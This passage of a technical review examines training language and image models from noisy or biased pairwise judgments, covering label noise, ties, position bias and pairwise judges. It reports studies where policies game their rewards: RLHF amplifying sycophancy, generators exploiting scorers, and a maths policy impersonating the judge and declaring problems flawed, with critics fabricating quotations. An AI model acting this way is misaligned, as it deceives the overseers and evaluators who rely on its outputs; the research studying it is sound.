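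The proof relies on comparing each response many times. It uses the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses once. With 300,000 comparisons, that means 774 responses with 773 comparisons each, so the label noise mostly averages out for each response. In a dataset that uses two new responses for every comparison, each response is compared only once, so the noise can average out only over features that responses share.

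Their experiments used data of this second kind, with up to 300,000 comparisons across 1,000 prompts. In the noisy version, they drew each verdict once using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of the verdicts, and kept them fixed throughout training. They then sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, chose among them by fitted reward, and found the number of samples that gave the highest gold reward.

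For the smallest reward model, a constant plus a multiple of √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. More data kept helping even when a third of the labels were wrong, as the first view predicts. However, finding the peak requires a gold evaluator, and the fit does not show whether noisy labels make gold reward fall sooner or faster past the peak. Aouad and colleagues also chose among samples or reweighted them instead of training a policy.

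### How a slight tilt becomes a strong habit

Raters may also slightly but consistently prefer answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can strengthen such a preference. *Sycophancy* here means endorsing a user's false belief. Suppose a user thinks that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 instead of 1889, and raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the mistake 55% of the time. The gap between the two answers is then about 0.2 units on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a reward model with unlimited data would learn that gap exactly.

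Suppose training then maximises reward minus β times the divergence from the starting policy. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the scores differ only by the 0.2 added for agreement, the odds of an agreeing answer grow by a factor of exp(0.2/β). If half of the original answers agreed with the user, the results are as follows.

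| Penalty weight β | Answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

The raters' preference is 55% in every row, and only the strength of optimisation changes. Random flips would not correct this bias, because they would weaken both the bias and the preference for accurate answers in the labels by the same factor.

Chance also typically gives a worthless feature a gap of 0.2 after 100 comparisons, and training amplifies both gaps in the same way. New labels from the same raters would remove the gap caused by chance but reproduce the one caused by the raters' bias.

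Whether agreement becomes more common depends on more than how often it wins. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than that of the corrections. Very weak optimisation makes agreement slightly less common, but with β at 1 it rises from 50% to 57%, because training nearly eliminates the bad answers and favours the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the average score gap determines the direction of change under weak optimisation, while the highest-scoring outputs matter more under strong optimisation.

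Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in public reward models. They added false beliefs to factual questions, with phrases such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The reward models gave agreement a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they chose the highest-scoring of N answers from another model, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others.

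Optimisation can therefore make a policy more or less sycophantic, depending on whether the reward model favours or penalises sycophancy. This experiment measured that preference in reward models but not in the labels used to fit them, so the link from labels to reward rests on the theory. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it covers consistent bias in the labels but not chance errors in a finite sample.

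### Losses designed for noisy labels

One might reply that researchers have already developed training losses for noisy labels. Robust DPO is an example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[(1 − e) × (loss with the recorded label) − e × (loss with the label reversed)] / (1 − 2e).

If each label has probability e of being randomly reversed, the average of this expression equals the loss on clean labels. Developers need to know e to apply the correction, which assumes that e is the same for every pair.

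A correction that is exact on average does not remove luck from a particular dataset. The output that won all ten comparisons still has ten wins, and the corrected loss falls without limit as that output's score rises. Conservative DPO, one of several methods that *PORT* (2026) reviews, softens the labels instead. At e = 0.3, it counts a recorded win as 70% of a win, so the best fit scores the lucky output only 0.85 units above its rival. This limits the error but still ranks the lucky output first.

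Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose loss functions whose values on a label and on its reverse always add up to the same constant. Uniform flips then shrink the differences in average loss between reward models without changing which one fits best, so the method does not require knowing e. They trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons, with some labels flipped at random, and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. The table shows the win rates on the UltraFeedback dataset.

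| Loss | No added flips | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Symmetric (sigmoid) loss | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The first two corrections were no better than standard DPO. The symmetric loss did better, but it was 3 points ahead before the researchers added any noise, so resistance to the added flips explains only part of its lead. Even standard DPO lost only 4.8 points with 40% of the labels flipped, which fits the view that random noise mainly weakens learning.

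These methods assume that the chance of an error does not depend on what the two outputs contain. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. Their guarantee requires error rates below one half, but this rater is wrong whenever the older model's answer is better. They acknowledge that real errors often depend on the outputs. The usual tests do not cover such errors either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, follows a standard protocol of flipping a fixed share of labels at random.

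Whatever loss is used, the labels alone can't show whether the raters' 55% preference for agreement is a bias or a real difference in quality. Shapira and colleagues' proposed correction therefore needs outside information from a detector for agreement with the user. It subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to prevent sycophancy from increasing (0.2 units in the Eiffel Tower example). They derived this penalty theoretically but did not train a policy with it.

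In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on the pair being compared. RIME is a method that looks for labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. The policies controlled simulated robots. A program compared clips of their movements, with 10% to 40% of its verdicts reversed.

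HalfCheetah, a running robot, scored 473 on average when 30% of the labels were flipped uniformly at random. It scored only 182 when the same share of errors fell on the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate. A wrong label on such a pair barely contradicts the reward model, so it is hard for RIME to detect. But for a walking robot, the same change raised the score from 363 to 498, so errors of this kind are not always worse than uniform ones.

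Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no explicit defence against noise. RIME did not come first in 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, or in 63% and 56% of the settings for two other robots. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result suggests that RIME did worse than the others. These were control tasks and RIME filters labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about losses for language models.

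Another of their experiments shows that the same overall error rate can lead to very different results. A small vision-language model compared images of a cart balancing a pole and got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong. The policy trained on its judgments scored −201, while one trained on labels randomly flipped at the same rate scored −2,237 (higher is better). Most of the vision-language model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, so the reward model could still learn to tell good positions from bad ones.

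## What happens when the judge cannot tell two outputs apart

A wrong verdict on two nearly identical outputs does little harm by itself, because the loser was hardly better than the winner. The harm can add up if training compares each new policy only with the previous one. The policy could then get slightly worse many times in a row and still win every comparison.

### A judge with a threshold

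*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies a judge with a threshold, δ. If two options differ in true quality by more than δ, the judge picks the better one. If they differ by δ or less, it may pick either one, and repeating the comparison won't necessarily change its choice. The idea comes from psychology, where the *just noticeable difference* is the smallest difference a person can reliably detect, for example between two weights.

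On close pairs, the smooth judges described earlier choose almost at random. A judge with a threshold may follow any rule on them, including one that a policy can exploit. The threshold model therefore allows fresh noise, persistent error and triggerable error, as long as they affect only close pairs. This restriction lets Ajtai and colleagues prove results about true quality, whereas the dueling-bandit theorems concern only the option that the judge's verdicts favour.

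Even so, no method can guarantee finding the best output. Suppose three outputs have qualities 0, δ and 2δ. The judge may prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, since both gaps are within the threshold, but it must prefer the third to the first. Each output then has one win and one loss, so the verdicts don't favor any of them, and every method risks choosing the one that is 2δ below the best.

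Comparing every pair and choosing the output with the most wins gives an output at most 2δ worse than the best. Let x be the best output and y an output more than 2δ worse. Any output that y beats is at most δ better than y, so it is more than δ worse than x, and x beats it too. Since x also beats y, x has more wins than y, so y cannot be chosen.

Comparing every pair of n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Ajtai and colleagues give the same guarantee with at most about 2n^1.5 comparisons. Their method repeatedly takes about √n outputs, compares every pair among them, and eliminates every output that loses to the group's winner.

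*Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that needs fewer than 2n comparisons on average if the judge's verdict on every pair is fixed before the search begins. The method picks an output at random, compares it with all the others, keeps only those that beat it, and repeats until one is left. The best output can drop out only when the picked output is within δ of it. Every output that survives that round has beaten the picked one, so it is at most 2δ below the best.

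For 10,000 outputs, the numbers are as follows.

| Method | Comparisons | Largest possible loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 49,995,000 | 2δ |
| Ajtai and colleagues | at most 2,000,000 | 2δ |
| Acharya and colleagues, settled verdicts | under 20,000 on average | 2δ |
| Compare each winner with the next output | 9,999 | 9,999δ |

A judge that adapts its verdicts to earlier comparisons is harder to handle, because it could make each randomly picked output lose to all the others, so that every round eliminated only one. For such judges, Acharya and colleagues have another method that stays within 2δ with probability 1 − ε and needs on the order of n log(1/ε) comparisons. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) extends this work to full rankings. With high probability, on the order of n(log n)² comparisons produce a ranking in which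 no two outputs in the wrong order differ by more than 4δ. A language model that sees two outputs at a time and always answers the same way does not adapt its verdicts, but a person who remembers earlier comparisons may.

The last row of the table most resembles training against the previous policy. If the outputs arrive in order from best to worst, each δ below the one before, a judge that picks the worse of every close pair ends with the worst output. A random order reduces this damage but doesn't prevent it. Acharya and colleagues construct a case that, with 65,536 outputs, has one output of quality 4δ, 15 of 3δ, 240 of 2δ, 3,840 of δ and 61,440 of 0. The judge again picks the worse of any close pair. The last output at each level usually arrives after the last one at the level above, so the current winner's quality falls one level at a time. With probability at least 75%, the final winner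 has quality 0.

### Small losses that add up

Economists usually assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people cannot detect very small differences. In a well-known illustration, the first of 401 cups of coffee contains one cube of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but many people would prefer the first cup to the last, which contains five cubes.

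In a *semiorder*, one option is better than another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold δ. These preferences are transitive, because two gaps larger than δ add up to more than 2δ. A judge that reports a tie whenever the gap is δ or smaller therefore never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles can appear if the judge has to pick a winner for every pair.

Suppose the judge picks the longer output whenever two outputs are within δ of each other in quality. In each round of training, the new policy pads its answers more than the last one did, which makes them 0.9δ worse.

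| Round | Quality compared with the start | Against the previous policy | Against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9δ | wins | wins |
| 2 | −1.8δ | wins | loses |
| 5 | −4.5δ | wins | loses |
| 10 | −9δ | wins | loses |

After ten rounds, the policy has won every comparison with its predecessor but is 9δ worse than when it started. The first three versions already form a cycle, in which the first round's policy beats the starting policy, the second round's beats the first round's, and the starting policy beats the second round's.

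The policy gets steadily worse only if the changes that win near-ties also tend to lower quality, as padding does. Near-ties do not themselves favour worse outputs, since a longer answer that was 0.9δ better would have won just as surely. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower quality by 0.9δ, the policy would typically end up about 2.8δ above or below its starting quality after ten rounds.

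Training against a fixed reference of the starting quality would prevent most of the decline. A longer policy could beat the reference only while its quality was less than δ below the reference's, so the second round's policy would lose. A developer who trains against recent versions could detect the decline with a single match between the final policy and the first.

This protection depends on the judge using length only to settle near-ties. If extra length always counts in an answer's favour, enough of it can offset any loss of quality. In an earlier example, a feature that earned a bonus of one Bradley–Terry unit from the judge won 62% of comparisons, even though it lowered true quality by half a unit. If each round adds that much padding, then after ten rounds the policy is five units worse than the starting policy, but the judge rates it five units better and prefers it in more than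 99% of comparisons.

A fixed reference also becomes less useful as the policy improves. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on creative writing with a judge that compares two outputs. They considered using a good output from an earlier round as the reference, but found that the policy soon surpassed it. Instead, they compared the outputs in each group with one drawn at random from the same group, so the reference changed along with the policy, as in the example of the padded answers.

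None of the studies described here shows a trained policy getting worse through a series of near-ties, so the case for this kind of decline rests on theory. Jia and colleagues did not test for it directly, but one of their results is evidence against it in their own training. People compared one of the trained models with its starting model on 166 writing tasks and rated the trained model better on 47, worse on 13 and the same on 106. A large decline would probably have shown up, although the 106 ties could hide small differences in either direction.

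### Ways to settle a tie

The decline in the example depends on the rule for settling ties. The table shows how often the new policy wins under each rule in a near-tie where its answer is longer and 0.9δ worse.

| Rule for near-ties | New policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 100% |
| Pick the answer shown first, with the new policy always first | 100% |
| Pick the answer shown first, in random order | 50% |
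| Toss a fair coin | 50% |
| Give each answer half a win | 50% |
| Count a tie as a loss for the new policy | 0% |

Deciding these comparisons with a fair coin removes the reward for length, but it also removes any signal about quality. If training averages many verdicts, the coin tosses cancel out and the policy stays roughly where it is. But suppose a method keeps each new version that wins a single comparison. If it were offered ten successive changes that each lowered quality by 0.9δ, it would accept five on average and lose 4.5δ in quality. This would not count as exploitation, because the win rate would stay near 50% throughout.

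Giving each output half a win for a tie has the same average effect as tossing a coin. But coin tosses lead GRPO to reinforce whichever tied outputs happened to win most often, while half wins give them all 0.5, so their adjusted rewards are zero. Learning then stops once most of a policy's outputs are within δ of one another, much as it did with the checker that accepted near misses.

Counting ties as losses for the new policy prevents the decline but also rejects improvements smaller than δ. Jia and colleagues use a version of this rule within each group, where an output receives a reward of +1 if it scores strictly higher than the reference and −1 otherwise. Their judge gives decimal scores from 0 to 10, so two outputs it can hardly tell apart may still get different scores.

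The last two rules in the table require a judge that admits to ties. A judge that must always name a winner has to use something to decide, and if that is a feature such as length, the policy can learn to produce it. (Two wrong answers to a mathematics problem are tied on correctness, so a forced choice between them also has to rest on something else.)

### Position bias

Text judges, like the image judges described earlier, can favour whichever answer comes first. Jia and colleagues showed Claude-3.5-Sonnet 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders, and it gave the higher score to the first answer about 60% of the time. An unbiased judge would have done so half the time. If a training program always put the new policy's answer first, a bias of this size would give the policy a win rate of about 60% against an equally good opponent.

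Randomising the order removes this advantage. Suppose that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers with probability f. An answer that appears first half the time wins

½f + ½(1 − f) = ½

of its comparisons, whatever the value of f.

Position bias still weakens the signal when one answer is better. If appearing first is worth one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, an answer that is one unit better wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. It wins 69% of the time on average, compared with 73% under an unbiased judge. With a position bias worth three units, the average falls to 55%. When the order is random, position bias therefore acts much like randomly flipping some of the judge's verdicts, which slows learning without rewarding any feature.

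Randomising the order of the two outputs does not remove a judge's bias toward a feature, even if the bias is stronger in one position. If long answers win 80% of near-ties when they come first and 40% when they come second, they still win 60% on average.

Jia and colleagues also reduced the bias in the judge itself. They kept 500 pairs on which Claude's verdict matched the known preference in both orders, and fine-tuned their own judge on them. At first, the new judge favoured the second answer. After further training on pairs in both orders, it chose the first answer close to 50% of the time on average, although the rate still varied between batches. Giving more weight to correct verdicts for the less favoured position reduced that variation.

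### How often judges tie

Judges that score each output separately can produce many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score. The reference scores used to represent true quality were tied in only 16% of pairs, so they differed in most of the pairs that the judge scored as ties.

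These ties made the scores a poor guide for choosing the best answer. Choosing the highest-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

Landesberg then gave the same judge 7,000 pairs and asked which answer was better, with ties allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9%. The share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 easy pairs, each with one deliberately unhelpful answer, inflate both figures.

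The judge's scores tied on 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When asked directly which output was better, the judge named a winner on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% on the smallest reference-score gaps to 94.1% on the largest. A forced choice can therefore recover many real differences that the judge's scores miss. In the threshold model, this means that δ depends on the question the judge is asked as well as on the judge.

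The gain did not carry over when Landesberg compared every pair among four answers and chose the one with the most wins. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 as the judge achieved 68.6% of the possible improvement this way, compared with 79.8% when it scored each answer separately. On 100 prompts, a smaller judge, GPT-4.1-mini, achieved 12.3% with pairwise comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. These samples are small, but they show that reducing ties does not always lead to better choices.

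Landesberg also adjusted five judges' scores for answer length. This broke many ties and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved by 2.6 percentage points on average. But the adjusted scores agreed with the reference about which of two answers was better 3.7 percentage points less often, because the new tie-breaks did not follow quality. GPT-5's own errors showed no systematic bias toward long or short answers in this dataset, so the judge in the padding example is not necessarily typical.

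Most of these comparisons were between different models or system prompts. Training usually compares several answers from one policy, which may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot of that kind with only 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini tied on 69% of pairs, and its choices achieved 2% of the possible improvement. Landesberg did not train a policy on any of these verdicts.

### Teaching a reward model about ties

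Developers who fit reward models often discard ties and keep only the pairs with a winner. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the reward model easier to exploit. The usual loss trains the model to score winners far above losers, but it does not directly limit how much the scores of two good outputs can differ. If some good outputs share a superficial feature, the model may score them far above other good outputs. A policy trained on those scores will then learn to produce that feature.

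Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good outputs and treat each pair as half a win for either side. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tied pair is

½ log(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ log(1 + exp(d)).

The loss for a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3. For a pair with a winner, the loss keeps falling as the winner's score moves further above the loser's.

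Lian and colleagues tested the idea on generated videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail for faults such as deformed bodies and impossible movements. The researchers paired passes with fails to make 350,000 pairs with a winner, and passes with other passes to make 150,000 ties. They then trained HunyuanVideo, a video generator, against reward models fitted with and without ties. They used two outside measures to track how realistic the people looked and how good the motion was.

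| Pairs used to fit the reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass–fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Pass–fail and pass–pass | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Pass–fail, pass–pass and fail–fail | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Adding ties between passes hardly changed the reward model's accuracy but roughly doubled the gain in realism. With a different reward model design, the same ties raised realism from 0.867 to 0.886. The ties also shrank the advantages of the top-ranked videos in each GRPO group, as expected if the ties had flattened unusually high scores.

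The evidence that ties reduce exploitation is indirect. Exploitation would appear as rising reward with flat or falling quality, but training improved both outside measures even without ties. Labelled ties made training more effective, possibly because they reduced exploitation. Both measures are also automated, and Lian and colleagues report a single result for each setting.

The last row of the table shows that a false tie can do harm. Two failing videos may differ greatly, since one might show a slightly bent finger and the other a melting face. Treating such pairs as ties removed nearly all of the benefit in realism and left motion quality below the result without ties. That version also used a different loss function, which may explain part of the drop. Lian and colleagues recommend labelling two passes as a tie only if passing means the videos have the same underlying quality, not merely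 that both cleared a threshold.

The same caution applies to a judge that reports a tie whenever two outputs are within δ of each other. These labels would stop a reward model from favouring the padded answers in the earlier example, but they would also teach it that each version was as good as the one before. If the data contained only comparisons between successive versions, the best fit would give every version the same score, even though the final version was 9δ worse than the first.

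Comparing more distant versions would correct this. For example, the judge might compare each pair among the starting policy and the next two versions once, declare a tie between neighbours, and pick the starting policy over the second round's policy. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives the three versions scores of about 0.76, 0 and −0.76. It ranks them correctly and predicts that each version would beat the next one 68% of the time, although the judge could not tell neighbours apart.

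## Whether judging in pairs makes exploitation harder or easier

Most of the experiments on triggerable errors used judges that saw one output at a time, so they don't show whether a judge that compares pairs is harder or easier to exploit. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites mixed results on a related question, whether to fit reward models to pairs or to individual scores. Pairs worked better for mathematical reasoning and for ranking speech quality, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

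### What a rival output adds

If an answer says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, a judge that reads it alone may miss the error. If a second answer says 1889, at least one of them must be wrong, which gives the judge a reason to check. Kenton and colleagues tried pairwise rewards partly for this reason, hoping that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to convince of an incorrect one.

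Comparing two answers helps the judge catch a mistake only if the other answer gets that point right, and two answers from the same policy often make the same mistake. *Writing-RL* (2025) instead compares the policy's text with a high-quality reference. It also always shows the policy's text second, so that position bias favors the reference.

*UniCreative* (2026) argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that comparing outputs reduces the bias toward wordy text that scoring models often have. GRPO already removes part of the ambiguity, because subtracting the group's average cancels any bias that raises every answer's score equally, but it doesn't remove errors that favour some answers over others.

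A third argument, from Wang, Li and colleagues' *Pref-GRPO* (2025), is that GRPO can exaggerate small differences in score when it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Scoring models often give similar images nearly the same score. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.01, an image that scores only 0.02 above average receives an adjusted reward of +2. Training then responds strongly to a difference that may be noise or a slight bias. Wang and colleagues call this an *illusory advantage*. They propose rewarding each image by its share of pairwise wins instead, because win rates are more spread out.

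The wider spread cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides both scores and win rates by their standard deviation, so the adjusted rewards in every group have the same standard deviation. But win rates do limit outliers. If one of eight images scores slightly above seven almost identical ones, its adjusted reward is about +2.65. Ranking the eight images and using their win rates reduces this to +1.53. The order stays the same, so if a scoring model gives dark images slightly higher scores, the darkest image still wins all its comparisons.

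### Images and creative writing

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. In the main version, a reward model compared all 28 pairs of images for each prompt. In other versions, scoring models rated each image separately. They then tested the generators on 600 new prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether the images contained the details each prompt asked for, and a separate model rated how attractive the images were.

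| Reward used in training | Match with prompt | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise reward model | 69.46 | 6.52 |

Both scoring models led to visible exploitation. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward, they became unnaturally dark. The generator trained on pairwise comparisons kept its original style.

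The fourth row of the table helps separate the effect of win rates from that of the new reward model. Wang and colleagues took the UnifiedReward scores, counted the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner, and trained on the resulting win rates. This raised the match with the prompt by only 0.70 points. The other 5.14 points came with the switch to the pairwise reward model, which may simply have been a better judge. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the appearance of the images, which darkened much less after the scores were converted to win rates. This is better evidence that win rates themselves help, because the scores came from the same model, but it is based on example images rather than a measurement.

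There is also reason for some caution about the automated measures. Measured attractiveness rose even for the generator trained on HPSv2, whose images tended to be oversaturated. Gemini's checks agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random. The score for matching the prompt fell from 69.46 to 67.92, but the generator kept about four-fifths of its improvement over the untrained one. This fits the view that random noise mainly slows learning.

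Jia and colleagues found a similar contrast in creative writing. They trained one copy of a language model with their pairwise judge and another with a reward model that scored each text alone. Early in training, some of the second copy's responses turned into gibberish. It also padded its responses with explanations of how well they met the request. These explanations averaged 417 units of length, compared with 58 for the copy trained on pairs. On a held-out evaluator that agreed well with people, scores rose from 1.23 before training to 3.84 for the pairwise copy and 2.83 for the other.

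The pairwise judge achieved this even though it agreed with recorded preferences less often, on 57.5% of one set of creative writing pairs compared with 64.7% for the scoring model. But the pairwise judge also wrote a critique before giving its verdict, and Jia and colleagues used a different training algorithm with it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of judging in pairs.

Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with models that had already been fine-tuned for writing, and asked people to judge the results. People preferred the model trained on pairs on 28 tasks, preferred the other model on 18, and rated the two equally on 120. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur nearly one time in five.

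### What a close comparison rewards

Comparison can also draw the judge's attention to differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave language-model judges pairs of answers in which both followed all the formatting instructions in a prompt. One answer in each pair was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges only had to decide which answer followed the instructions better, and they could declare a tie.

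The four judges declared ties on 2% to 7% of the pairs. When they scored the answers separately on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time.

In another test, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of existing answers and rewrote the losing one in one of these styles without changing its facts. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored the answers separately. When an answer broke one or two of the formatting instructions, making it more assertive made the judges much less likely to pick the better answer in a pair, but hardly affected their separate scores.

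These results complement Landesberg's finding that direct comparison revealed many real differences that scoring each answer separately had missed. When judges compare two answers, they seem to become more sensitive to small differences of every kind, including style. A policy could exploit this sensitivity because it can easily learn to sound assertive, but Tripathi and colleagues did not train a policy on the verdicts.

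### Training against a weaker judge

As a side experiment in their study of debate, Kenton and colleagues used pairwise rewards to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

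In the baseline, the judge read one solution and voted eight times independently on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so a solution with six earned 0.75.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key. The correlation is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For example, if 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones, the correlation is 0.69. If the judge later accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 69% to 92%, but the correlation falls to 0.29.

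The baseline followed this pattern, with the correlation falling steadily as reward rose. The policy learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and add comments posing as the judge or another participant. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

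In the debate version, the same policy also played the critic, and the judge read both texts before voting. If the solver earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. Critiques had a limit of 50 to 150 words because accuracy had collapsed in early experiments without one.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
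| Rewards from the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true rewards. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had a higher peak than the baseline, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. The difference after the peak matters more, because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and may not know when to stop training. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its highest level instead of falling as it had in the baseline, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer.

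Critics helped despite their flaws. Some critiques identified steps that the solver had skipped, but others raised trivial objections to the wording of the problem. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did so, because it received more reward when the solver lost. Results were similar to the baseline or worse when the critic did not learn alongside the solver, and also when debates allowed draws.

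The baseline policy exploited the judge faster when the judge was a weaker version that could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Debate again helped, and it helped more when the solver could reply to the critic, which brought accuracy almost up to the level of debate with the ordinary judge. However, critics facing the weaker judge often bluffed, and some made up quotations from the solution.

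Another experiment suggests why exploitation carries over so easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning from the answer key transferred much less well to new ones, while learning to convince the judge still transferred fairly well. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more question-specific. If so, a policy could learn to trigger many of the judge's errors.

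In the pairwise test, only the solution the judge chose earned a reward. Kenton and colleagues compared this with a baseline in which the judge voted seven times on each solution, so both methods used the same number of judgments. The policy exploited the pairwise judge faster. It learned to satisfy the judge's preferences more efficiently, but these depended on more than correctness.

This preliminary experiment had no separate validation problems, and Kenton and colleagues did not examine the winning solutions in detail. But both arms used the same judge model, and the results were scored against an answer key, so it tests judging in pairs more directly than the creative writing experiment does. In a later summary, Kenton and colleagues report that a single policy trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried.

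### When both answers are right or both are wrong

One likely explanation for the faster exploitation is that correctness often cannot decide the winner of a pair. If each of two independent answers has a 70% chance of being correct, both are correct 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. In those 58% of pairs, a judge that must choose a winner has to use something other than correctness.

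The true share is usually higher, because some problems are easier than others. Suppose that the policy answers half the problems correctly 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but about 70% of its pairs are now both right or both wrong. In general, if p is the accuracy on a problem, the share of such pairs is

p² + (1 − p)²,

and its average over problems is lowest when all the problems are equally hard. The share also grows as the policy masters a problem, reaching 82% at an accuracy of 90%.

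Suppose the judge always picks the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise picks the more confident one. If 70% of the policy's answers are correct, being correct raises an answer's win rate by 50 percentage points, and sounding confident raises it by 29 points on average. If the same judge instead graded each answer on its own and accepted only correct ones, a confident tone would not help. Judging in pairs can therefore reward style even if the judge never makes a mistake about correctness.

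A confident tone would reduce accuracy only if it made the policy worse at mathematics or led the judge to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. Kenton and colleagues did not report how their judge decided between two correct or two wrong solutions, so this explanation is an inference. Their baseline may also have rewarded style somewhat, since one correct solution could receive eight favourable votes and another only seven.

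Allowing ties would remove this reward if the judge declared one whenever two outputs were equally correct, but the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested rarely did.

### When the gold evaluator is deceived too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied general requests that have no answer key. They used verdicts from a gold evaluator, the large language model gpt-oss-120b, to train two smaller pairwise judges, both based on Qwen3-8B. One judge named the winner immediately and agreed with the gold evaluator on 90.0% of test pairs. The other, which was also trained on the gold evaluator's reasoning, reasoned in writing before naming the winner and agreed on 94.8%.

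Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding outputs by their win rates within each group. They measured progress against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

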